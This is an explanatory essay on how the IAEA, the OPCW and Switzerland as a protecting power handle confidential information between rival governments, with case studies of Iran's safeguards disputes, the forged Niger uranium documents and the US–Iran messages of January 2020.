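Unlike the ICRC, which can share its findings only with the government that runs a prison, the IAEA has to tell other governments, including a state's rivals, whether that state is keeping its promises. It protects the state's information mainly by collecting as little as it can and by reporting its conclusions without most of the data behind them.

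Most of the rules come from INFCIRC/153, a 1972 model agreement for states that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons without nuclear arms. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints it. These states accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Since 1997 many have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

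### Counting uranium without learning how the plant works

A state first declares all its nuclear material, then reports each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 allows the agency to require "only the minimum amount of information and data" it needs for its task.

IAEA inspectors can work with little information because their main method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. If a physical count finds 109.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. If the standard deviation of the measurements is 0.3 kg, a gap of up to 0.6 kg lies within two standard deviations and does not count as evidence of a loss. Inspectors need weights, compositions and the accuracy of the instruments for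 this calculation, but they do not need to know the plant's manufacturing process.

They do not have to measure every container either. The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), gives a formula for the number to check, $n$:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of containers, $D$ is the number a thief would have to tamper with to get enough material to worry the agency, and $\beta$ is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. If a thief would have to tamper with five of 100 containers and the acceptable chance of missing the theft is 10%, inspectors check 37. The formula assumes that their instruments make no significant errors.

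Inspectors need more information under the Additional Protocol because they also look for material that a state has not declared. The state must therefore describe its fuel-cycle research, the buildings on its nuclear sites and its exports of certain equipment.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data-centre operators could file similar inventories of their chips and servers in confidence. The inventories would show how much computing power a developer has but not how the developer uses it. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand the inventories.

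### Secrets that stay in the plant

The agency needs some information about a plant's design to plan its checks. Under paragraph 8, a state can ask inspectors to read the most sensitive design information on its own premises, where the documents remain. The state must keep them available for further review. In the United States, a company sends this request to the NRC, identifying the document and giving its reasons. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the agency can read the document.

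Inspectors can still remember what a drawing showed, but a drawing that stays at the plant cannot be stolen from the agency's headquarters in Vienna. By contrast, the intruders at the ICRC reached records on half a million people at once. The drawback is that the agency depends on the state whenever it needs to see a drawing again, and if the state closes the plant to inspectors, they lose access to the drawings too.

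During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance and examine the plant's accounting and operating records. They normally give 24 hours' notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), and a week's notice elsewhere. They may make some visits unannounced. The state can reject a particular inspector. If it claims that unusual circumstances require tighter limits on access, it must work out an arrangement with the agency, and the Director General must report that arrangement to the 35-nation Board of Governors.

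Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, are a difficult case because their machine designs are valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants a nuclear bomb. At plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, inspectors can make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. They look around, measure radiation, apply seals and wipe surfaces to collect dust. The dust can show whether the plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, without anyone opening a centrifuge.

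Article 7 of the Additional Protocol provides for "managed access", which a state can request to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons. For example, a state might cover a machine with a sheet or route inspectors away from a control room. The article does not list such methods, but it requires that they still let inspectors do whatever is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

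Inspectors might accept a cover over a machine if they could still take dust samples beside it. If the state also refused the samples, they would have little basis for any assurance. Under the article, the state and the agency settle such questions case by case, and they can disagree about how much access is enough.

### Who can open the file in Vienna

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 restricts information from inspections to staff who need it for their safeguards duties. But for each state, an evaluation group has to see all of it together to compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. The group's combined file probably reveals more than any single document in it, so the agency has to guard it most closely.

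The agency tightened its secrecy rules as it sought more information. Iran describes this history in a letter of complaint, which the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). According to the letter, the committee that drafted the Additional Protocol in the 1990s assumed that the Board would adopt a new confidentiality regime before or together with the protocol. The Board endorsed the regime in March 1997. Under these rules, a state can ask the agency to classify a document, and the agency cannot declassify it without the state's consent.

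Staff leaving the agency must affirm that they hold no confidential safeguards documents, and they promise not to pass on what they learned. The agency has less control over governments that read its reports.

### What other governments see

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The inspected state | The results of each inspection, usually within 60 days, and the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area |
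| The Board of Governors | An annual report with safeguards conclusions, and separate reports on cases such as Iran |
| Other member states | Reports to the Board, which Iran says are available through a restricted website called GovAtom |
| The public | The agency's annual report, and other information that the Board releases |

Under paragraph 5, the agency may give the Board specific information about a state, but "only to the extent necessary" for its safeguards work. This exception becomes much wider when the Board suspects a state. In November 2025 the Board asked for a report on Iran before each of its quarterly meetings. According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an article on an Iranian news site, the Board wanted the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium, and an inventory of its centrifuges.

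These reports often reach the press. The agency sent a confidential one to member states on 13 November 2026, and news agencies described it the same day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Tabnak printed what it claimed was the full text, obtained exclusively. A leaked Board report does not prove that an inspector talked, because diplomats from many countries can read it.

### Iran's complaints

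As early as September 2005, Iran complained in writing that Western media always published the Director General's confidential reports before the Board met. It also asked the agency to consider the threat of armed attack on Iranian nuclear facilities when handling Iran's information.

In the 2021 letter, INFCIRC/954, Iran extended the complaint, objecting that the reports gave quantities of nuclear material in grams and details of how it built and ran its facilities. It said that GovAtom had more than 1,000 users, some of whom had left their countries' missions but still had active accounts. It also accused former officials of breaking their duty of secrecy and named Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department. The letter does not identify any particular secret that he disclosed.

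The letter presents Iran's own case, and the agency circulated it without endorsing it. Its argument is strongest on publication. Paragraph 5 allows the Board to publish summarised information about a state's nuclear material only if the states directly concerned agree. The agency's 1968 rules let the Board publish summary lists without that consent, so the later text looks like a deliberate tightening. The argument is weaker on the confidential reports, because the same paragraph expressly allows the agency to give the Board specific information. Iran and the other governments disagree about how much detail is necessary.

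Iran wanted published figures to follow a supplementary arrangement that allows totals in "effective kilograms". For enriched uranium, this unit multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment level. The agency's public report of September 2026 estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025. Treating all of it as 60% gives:

$$440.9 \times 0.6^2 \approx 159 \text{ effective kilograms}$$

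The same total in effective kilograms could describe 196 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which is weapons grade, or almost four tonnes enriched to 20%. A summary in this unit would protect Iran's information but hide what other governments most want to know, which is how close the uranium is to weapons grade.

### After the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations, citing undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for safety reasons.

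Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext for the attack, and state media alleged that it had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, answered the first accusation by stressing that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. The claim about the scientists remains an allegation. The attackers would not have needed a leak to find the main enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, whose locations had been public for years.

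In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran ended the deal on 20 November. The same day, the Board adopted a resolution praising the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" (IAEA, 2025).

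A new war began in February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In October Grossi told the Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

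In the quarter before mid-November, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency proposed a gradual return to the other sites. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. This reflects missing evidence and does not show that Iran diverted anything.

At the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that Grossi had found no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause and effect, according to the Iranian state media outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*,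 2026).

Iran declared an enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the attacks on Iran began. The agency still does not know exactly where the facility is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Inspectors cannot verify uranium without knowing where it is, and an attacker needs the same information, so collecting less cannot solve this problem. If the agency reported everything the Board requested, the location of Iran's surviving uranium would reach the United States, a Board member that had bombed Iran's plants. The agency could instead tell the Board that it had measured the uranium and withhold the location, but the Board would have to accept less than it asked for, and Iran would have to trust the agency's staff with the location. Meanwhile, other governments cannot rule out that Iran is using the uranium for a weapon.

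### What chemical weapons inspectors have that the IAEA lacks

In a 2021 letter, Iran asked the IAEA to consider a commission to monitor confidentiality and settle disputes about it, like the one at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Confidentiality Annex is part of the treaty.

Members of the OPCW routinely receive one another's declarations, so the organisation needs detailed rules for handling them. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it marks it so, or if the Director-General judges that releasing it could cause harm. The OPCW uses three levels, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, with increasingly strict handling. Iran complained that the IAEA labelled its reports to the Board only for "restricted distribution", although Iran considered their contents confidential.

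The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may both collect only the minimum information they need, and both can leave sensitive papers at the plant. The chemical weapons treaty is more specific about managed access, listing methods such as shrouding equipment and logging off computers for inspections that one member demands of another. The IAEA is stricter with former staff, whose duty of secrecy has no end date, while the OPCW's secrecy agreements last for five years after an employee leaves.

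If a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate. If the dispute is between a member and the OPCW, a commission appointed by the members considers it. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to have internal procedures for alleged breaches, but the IAEA has no such commission. INFCIRC/153 does allow a state to take most disputes about its agreement to a panel of three arbitrators, an option that Iran's letter did not mention.

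A safeguards agreement is between the IAEA and the inspected state, so it places no direct duty on the other governments that read the Board's reports. Arbitration between Iran and the agency would not cover a third government whose diplomat gave a report to a journalist. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, requires its members to protect information they receive in confidence from the OPCW. Iran argued that every member of the Board must respect confidentiality because the Board is part of the agency, and asked the Director General to remind members of this responsibility. A new commission could examine how the agency's staff had handled a file, but it could do little about a government that leaked one unless the IAEA's members also accepted a binding duty of secrecy.

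## Checking whether submitted information is true: the forged Niger documents

Governments give the IAEA information about each other as well as about themselves. A state that reports a rival's secret weapons work may be right, mistaken or lying, and the agency can do serious harm by passing on an accusation it has not checked. In early 2003 it examined documents that seemed to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and within a month it found that they were forged.

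### How the claim reached the inspectors

In October 2001 a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, told the CIA that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. In February 2002 a second report gave what the service presented as the text of the agreement, which covered 500 tons a year of what was probably yellowcake, a lightly processed form of uranium ore. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about it. He came back doubting that any sale had taken place, but he also relayed a former prime minister's account of a 1999 meeting with Iraqis who might have wanted yellowcake. Most American analysts took this as support for the claim. In September 2002 the British government announced it had intelligence that Iraq had sought "significant quantities of uranium from Africa".

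The papers documenting the supposed contract surfaced the following month, when an Italian journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau was immediately suspicious, because an accompanying document described a joint military campaign by Iraq and Iran against the major powers and carried the same stamp as the contract papers. The CIA did not press for copies, because its analysts believed they already had the text.

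On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which sent inspectors back to Iraq. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reprints it. The Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes within 30 days and give inspectors unrestricted access, and threatened serious consequences if it did not comply. In paragraph 10 it asked other states to give the inspectors "any information related to prohibited programmes", including Iraqi attempts since 1998 to acquire prohibited items. It set no deadline or penalty for these states, which included Iraq's accusers.

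Iraq's declaration of 7 December did not mention Niger. On 19 December the State Department published a fact sheet accusing Iraq of concealing efforts to buy uranium there. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the IAEA later wrote that it had asked for the evidence "immediately after" the fact sheet appeared. A declassified CIA history, attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, dates a request from Jacques Baute, the head of the IAEA's Iraq office, to 6 January 2003. Both accounts would be right if Baute was repeating an earlier request. The United States handed over the documents on 4 February, a week after President Bush used the African uranium claim in his State of the Union address.

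The agency may have received the papers themselves partly through a misunderstanding. The State Department's intelligence bureau had argued for handing them over, but the CIA said in its covering note only that the information could go to the agency. American officials took this as permission to pass on the documents in their original language. This mattered because a summary would have contained no signatures or letterheads. The translation that the CIA received three days later no longer had the errors of format and grammar.

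The Americans told the agency that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims. The State Department analyst had given his colleagues a stronger warning in January, when he said the purchase agreement was probably a hoax.

### What the agency checked

Baute's office could not judge the papers by reading them alone, so it obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the two sets. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a statement that Director General Mohamed ElBaradei read to the Security Council, describes this comparison but does not list the errors. Unnamed sources described some of them to CNN (2003) a week later.

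One letter carried a supposed signature of Niger's president, Mamadou Tandja, which the sources called "childlike" and clearly not his. This was suspicious, though an aide might conceivably have signed for him. Another letter, dated October 2000, was harder to explain. It was on the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s, and its supposed signer had stopped being foreign minister 14 years earlier. The ministry might have been using up old stationery, but it would not have had a former minister sign the letter.

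The agency also asked the governments of Iraq and Niger about the reports, and both denied any deal. Their denials proved little, since both would have had reason to hide a sale that broke UN sanctions. More usefully, Iraq described a visit by one of its officials to several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999, and suggested that this visit had given rise to the reports. Inspectors had reason to be careful with any Iraqi testimony, because interviewees had at first insisted on recording their conversations and keeping the tapes.

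American officials had already looked into whether Niger could have carried out such a sale, which ElBaradei's statement did not discuss. A French-controlled consortium ran Niger's two uranium mines. In November 2001 its director told the American ambassador that there was no possibility that the government had diverted any of the 3,000 tons they produced. A secret sale of 500 tons would have taken a sixth of that. In October 2002 the CIA told the White House that one of the mines was flooded. These facts made a delivery very unlikely, but they did not rule out that Iraq had asked for uranium.

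Iraq probably did not need the uranium either. It already held about 550 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at a site that the IAEA inspected every year. It had also produced its own ore in the 1980s, according to the British government's Butler report, which the blog post *Niger Uranium, Some Background III* (2005) reprints in part. A secret weapons programme might still have wanted uranium that inspectors did not know about.

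On 3 March the agency told the American mission in Vienna that the documents were forgeries. The next day the United States learned that France, which had told the State Department in November that it believed the Niger story, had based its view on the same papers. To illustrate the effect of shared sources with invented numbers, suppose an analyst gives the claim a 20% chance of being true, and any government's report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports would raise the chance to about 87%. Three reports based on the same papers count as one and raise it only to about 43%. Once the papers are shown to be forged, the chance falls back to 20%.

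ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded". He promised to follow up any further evidence. He did not name the states that had supplied the documents.

### What the forgery left open

Two official inquiries in July 2004 considered the wider claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The British inquiry, led by the retired civil servant Lord Butler, judged that the British government's claim was well founded. Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and Britain had intelligence that they went to acquire uranium. The Washington Times (2004) quoted Butler's finding that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment, "and so the fact of the forgery does not undermine it".

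The US Senate's intelligence committee was more critical. In the *Niger Conclusions* of its report, it accepted that until the documents arrived in October 2002, analysts could reasonably have suspected that Iraq was seeking uranium. But it found that that month's American intelligence estimate, which described Iraq as "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, overstated what the agencies knew. It also criticised CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts for not examining the documents closely enough to see obvious problems, even after the State Department's warning.

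According to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, both inquiries showed that the two governments had a stronger case than most people had believed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, still regarded the claim as false. They disagreed partly because one was considering whether the claim was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and the other whether it was true. The evidence gathered after the invasion counts against the claim. American investigators in Iraq found no sign that the country had tried to buy uranium abroad after 1991. In June 2003 the CIA concluded in an internal memo that, without the false documents, it no longer had enough reporting to support the claim. Britain kept to its position but never published its evidence, which came from another government's intelligence service.

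The United States had also withheld some of its evidence. Waxman (2003), in *Regarding Legislation to Establish the Independent Commission on Intelligence About Iraq*, told Congress that the forged documents were the only evidence the administration had given the IAEA. A Pentagon memo written the day after ElBaradei's report objected that the agency had dismissed the claim without seeing the other intelligence. That intelligence consisted of the report on Wilson's trip, a fax that did not mention uranium, Iraq or Niger, and a tip about uranium in a warehouse in Benin. An American officer had visited the warehouse in December and seen only bales of cotton, though he had no radiation detector. The agency would probably have reached the same conclusion if it had seen all of this.

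### Why the check worked, and why it changed little

By 2003 the IAEA's staff had been studying Iraq's nuclear programme for twelve years. They knew its old uranium purchases and many of its scientists, and they brought in outside experts who agreed that the papers were false. But detecting this forgery did not take much nuclear expertise. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* quotes a senior IAEA official as saying the documents were "so bad" that he was astonished. The CIA had far more staff and could have had the same papers months earlier. The IAEA found the forgery because it did not assume the papers were authentic and had genuine Nigerien letters to compare them with.

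The agency could also question everyone involved. Resolution 1441 obliged Iraq to answer, and Niger's government cooperated. The agency asked the Americans for their evidence and gave them its analysis four days before the Council meeting, which left them time to object. They did not, and on 11 March the CIA wrote that it did not dispute the finding.

Finally, the agency was free to publish because the resolution directed the inspectors to report their results to the Council. The United States had made its accusation in public, and a custodian bound to complete secrecy could have corrected it only in private. ElBaradei corrected it publicly without identifying the disclosers.

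Yet the invasion began on 19 March, twelve days after ElBaradei spoke. American officials had held the papers for 118 days before giving them to the agency, which then needed 27 days to reject them. Congress had authorised the use of force in October 2002. The Niger claim was less important to the American case than it seemed to the public. The October intelligence estimate relied mainly on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools, so its main conclusion could stand without the Niger claim. ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably for rockets, but on 16 March Vice President Cheney said on television that the agency was wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme. Soon afterwards, according to the United Nations, the American government advised ElBaradei to withdraw his inspectors.

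The agency could inform the Council but had no vote in it. When the Council adopted the resolution, the United States had declared that nothing in the text prevented a state from defending itself. The agency also could not make the disclosers correct their own statements. In July 2004 the Senate committee found that neither the CIA nor the Defense Intelligence Agency had yet issued a correction outside its own organization.

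### Evidence that Iran could not see

From 2005, member states gave the IAEA material about Iran's alleged weapons work. The first large collection came from the United States, reportedly from a laptop taken out of Iran. It described work on a uranium compound known as "green salt", tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's nose cone to carry a new payload. The agency called this material the "alleged studies".

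In a work plan of August 2007, the agency agreed to give Iran access to the documents it held, and Iran agreed to review and respond to them. But the governments that had supplied the material restricted what the agency could share. In May 2008 ElBaradei reported that much of it had arrived only in electronic form and that the agency had no permission to give Iran copies. He later urged the governments to allow the agency to share copies. Their caution is understandable, because a document can reveal which office it came from and therefore who leaked it, and the leaker or the leaker's family may still live in the country.

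Iran replied that the documents were fabrications. It argued that it could not properly answer evidence it was not allowed to examine, that nobody had produced an original, and that genuine papers on secret weapons work would have carried secrecy markings. The Niger case supports part of this argument, because the clues that exposed that forgery were in the letterheads and signatures, which an electronic file may not reproduce faithfully. Iran did accept that some details in the documents were accurate, but said that the work had civilian or conventional military purposes.

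Since the agency could not settle the question by examining originals with Iran, it looked for evidence that did not depend on the documents. In a November 2011 report to its Board, it said it had questioned the state that supplied the collection about its sources and forensic tests. More than ten states had provided further information, including records of purchases and travel. The agency had also used satellite images, scientific publications and interviews, including one with a member of the smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran. It judged the information credible overall.

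The number of states was less reassuring than it sounds, because several governments may have relied on one source, as with the French assessment of Niger. Outsiders could not check whether they had. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, argued that the report's evidence of weapons work after 2004 was thin. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some work afterwards, but that none of it had gone beyond studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

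A later case shows how the agency can test an accusation without showing the accused where it came from. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly accused Iran of storing nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran could dispute how the particles got there without seeing Israel's files. This method works only when the alleged activity leaves physical traces. The 2011 report also described computer modelling of nuclear explosions, which leaves no such traces, so to investigate that the agency still had to rely on documents and on people willing to talk.

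## Carrying messages between enemies: Switzerland and other protecting powers

Switzerland, the protecting power for the United States in Iran, passes messages between Washington and Tehran without checking them, whereas the IAEA checks what governments tell it about Iran.

### Three governments have to agree

The *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* provides for protecting powers. If two states break off relations, Article 45 lets each entrust its embassy, archives, interests and citizens to "a third State acceptable to the receiving State". Under Article 46, a state with no mission in the host country can ask another state to protect its interests there temporarily, if the host consents first.

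A state can ask a neutral country to be its protecting power, or the neutral can offer, but the neutral and the host state must both agree. Any of the governments can therefore block the arrangement. After Saudi Arabia and Iran broke off relations in 2016, both accepted Switzerland as their protecting power. The Swiss government approved the mandate on 25 October 2017, and officials then signed agreements in Riyadh and Tehran, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA). The Trump administration asked Switzerland in April 2019 to represent the United States in Venezuela, but Venezuela's government had still not approved the following January, according to *Swiss Back Channel Helped Defuse U.S.-Iran Crisis* (Hinshaw, Parkinson and Faucon, Wall Street Journal, 2020).

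The Vienna Convention gives a protecting power's diplomats better legal protection than CERT/CC has. The host state cannot make them testify, and their papers are inviolable. Only their own government can waive their immunity, so neither Washington nor Tehran could authorize a Swiss ambassador to testify in an Iranian court. Other countries must let official messages through, including coded ones.

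In wartime, the Geneva Conventions give protecting powers a job closer to inspection than to carrying messages. The ICRC defines a protecting power as a state outside the conflict that has agreed to the role and has been designated by one side and accepted by its enemy. Its representatives may visit prisoner-of-war camps, speak to prisoners in private, hear their complaints and find a lawyer for a prisoner facing trial. According to the ICRC, warring states have not used this system in recent years, and the ICRC has come to serve as the substitute.

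### Passports and messages

Most of a protecting power's work concerns individual citizens. The Foreign Interests Section of the Swiss embassy in Tehran handles Americans' passport applications and changes of civil status and helps those in trouble, according to Swissinfo. This work requires consular staff, an office and a steady exchange of personal files, whereas carrying messages requires a secure line and access to the foreign minister. A mandate can include one task without the other. The 2017 agreements between Iran and Saudi Arabia covered consular services, while the American mandate of 1980 also made the Swiss a diplomatic liaison.

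A state can also have one country represent its interests and another carry its messages. Pakistan represents Iran's interests in the United States, but Iran has used the Swiss to send messages to the White House.

Swiss diplomats call the messenger's role "the postman". One person described the rule to Swissinfo as "Nothing of me should be in the message." But Swiss diplomats do more than carry messages. When the FDFA reported a prisoner exchange in June 2020, it listed negotiating with both states among Switzerland's functions. The Swiss ambassador to Tehran also regularly went to Washington to brief the Pentagon, the State Department and intelligence officials on Iranian politics, according to Hinshaw and colleagues. He may never have told them anything Iran had said in confidence, but Iran had no way to check.

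### The messages of January 2020

On 3 January 2020, an American drone strike outside Baghdad airport killed General Qassem Soleimani, who commanded the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In the following days, the American and Iranian governments were much more restrained in the messages they sent through the Swiss than in public.

| Date (Washington) | In public | Through the Swiss |
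|---|---|---|
| 3 January | A Guards commander promises "severe revenge" | The United States urges Iran not to escalate; Iran answers in writing that evening |
| 4 January | Trump tweets that he has picked 52 Iranian targets | No reported message |
| 5 January | Foreign Minister Javad Zarif mocks the threat on Twitter | Iran protests formally; Zarif also sends a more restrained message |
| 7 January | Iran fires 16 missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq | Iran says its retaliation is over |
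| 8 January | Trump says Iran "appears to be standing down" | No reported message |

Washington sent its first message as soon as it had confirmed the death. The message reached an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss embassy, on a Swiss government network linking Tehran with Bern and Washington. Only the most senior officials had the key cards to use the equipment. The specialist blog post *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020) explains that this suited both sides because encrypting a direct line would have required them to use the same algorithms, and governments do not like to share their cipher systems. On the Swiss line only the Swiss needed the equipment, but they could presumably also read the messages.

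A Swiss diplomat then took the message to the Iranian foreign ministry. American and Swiss officials told Hinshaw and colleagues that Ambassador Markus Leitner handed it to Zarif in person. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss deliver US message to Iran over Soleimani killing*, the Swiss ministry said that day that its chargé d'affaires, who stands in for an ambassador, delivered it after hearing Iran's position. Press TV's *Iran summons Swiss envoy for second time in single day* (2020) also mentions a chargé, whom the Iranians called back that evening to collect their reply. The two accounts from that day are probably right.

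The Swiss could keep the message secret themselves, but they could not stop Iran from disclosing it. That night Ali Fadavi, the deputy commander of the Guards, told state television that the Americans had said "if you want to get revenge, get revenge in proportion to what we did". Zarif called the message foolish in another television interview, as The Times of Israel's *Iran says US has asked for ‘proportionate response’ to Soleimani’s killing* (2020) reported.

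Pulse's *Seven Days in January*, a republished New York Times investigation, describes how the exchange ended. American intelligence, not the Swiss, warned that Iranian missiles were coming, and troops took shelter. After the barrage, Iran sent word through the Swiss that its reprisal was complete. Trump and his secretary of state saw the message within five minutes of the Swiss receiving it. The Iranians did not know that Trump had already approved strikes on an oil and gas facility and a command ship in case Iran's response called for them.

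Participants gave the channel much of the credit. A senior American official told Hinshaw and colleagues that the Swiss system was "like a light that never turns off". An Iranian official said that in the desert "even a drop of water matters". According to the New York Times account, Iran's last message persuaded Trump to stand down.

Trump had other reasons to stop. The missiles had killed nobody, although New Lines Magazine's *Target Trump* notes that they severely injured some American personnel. Zarif also announced on Twitter within hours that Iran had "concluded" its response and did not want war. The private message contained little that Trump could not soon have read in public, but it arrived faster and undoubtedly came from Iran's government. It may have mattered a great deal in the first hour. Most of those who praised the channel were unnamed officials whose governments had reason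 to appear calm and responsible afterwards.

### Competition from Oman, Qatar and Pakistan

Switzerland held 219 mandates for 35 states at the height of the Second World War, and 24 in 1973. It now has about seven. Governments now have more intermediaries to choose from, and some can do more than deliver messages.

When Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader in March 2025, he sent the letter through the United Arab Emirates, according to The Iran Primer. Oman then mediated several rounds of nuclear talks. The next round was due in Oman's capital on 15 June, but Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and the meeting never took place. Qatar helped to arrange the ceasefire later that month, just after Iran had fired missiles at an American base on Qatari soil.

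Switzerland closed its Tehran embassy during the June fighting. The FDFA's *Switzerland reopens its embassy in Iran* (2025) said the return of Swiss diplomats put the country "once again in a position to fulfil its role", which suggests that their absence had limited what Switzerland could do.

In February 2026 American envoys held three more rounds of talks with Iranian officials, in Oman and Switzerland. Hvylya's *Iran rejects free nuclear fuel*, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the envoys told Trump a deal was probably possible but would take months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Two days later the Swiss ministry said that its channel had stayed active and worked in both directions, according to Reuters' *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says*.

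Later in March the last six Swiss staff left Tehran by land, and the embassy closed again. According to the Russian site News.ru, a ministry spokeswoman said this time that messages travelled over secure links and did not need diplomats in the city. That may be true of the transmission, but it is unclear how the Swiss get a message to an Iranian minister without anyone there to hand it over. Iran's embassy in Bern is one possible route.

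Outsiders cannot tell how much either side used the channel. In Swissinfo's *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing*, Daniel Moeckli, head of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, called it one of many channels between the two countries and thought it might have lost some momentum.

Pakistan hosted the main talks that April, and they ended without agreement. In *Switzerland's former ambassador to Iran*, Philippe Welti (2026), who once represented American interests in Tehran as Swiss ambassador, argued that neither side fully trusts Pakistan. He pointed out that Pakistan had bombed Iranian territory in January 2024 and had helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. But Welti was arguing for Switzerland, his former employer, and both governments had chosen to negotiate in Pakistan anyway. Unlike a messenger, which has little to offer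 beyond discretion, a mediator that has its own relations with each side can press for concessions.

The war still had no settlement after 100 days, according to Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026). In late June the two sides met at a secluded hotel in Switzerland, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported. Swissinfo describes talks at a Qatari-owned hotel in the Swiss mountains, where Switzerland provided security and Qatar paid for the rooms. In August the Swiss ministry told the Russian agency RIA Novosti that it was in contact with both governments about possible negotiations.

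### Losing the neutral's reputation

Ukraine broke off relations with Russia when Russia invaded in February 2022, and later asked Switzerland to represent its interests there. Switzerland was willing, but the Russian foreign ministry refused in August 2022, saying that Switzerland had lost its neutrality by joining Western sanctions. Switzerland had adopted the European Union's sanctions four days after the invasion. Its government maintained that neutrality requires a country to stay out of wars but does not forbid economic sanctions.

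The Swiss argument may be sound, but it could not help Ukraine, because the Vienna Convention requires the host state to accept the protecting power and does not require its objections to be fair. Russia had accepted Switzerland as Georgia's representative in Moscow, so its complaint was about what the Swiss had done since the invasion. Franziska Roth has accused Switzerland of making the opposite choice with Iran, by holding back from some sanctions to protect its mandate there. A neutral state that wants to remain acceptable to everyone may have to stay silent about a government it would otherwise punish, or even keep trading with it.

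Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments, and Swiss neutrality helped it win their trust. In February 2020, American and German news organisations revealed that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had secretly taken over the company in 1970. This gave them easier access to the encrypted messages of more than 100 countries. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that the company's machines were weakened.

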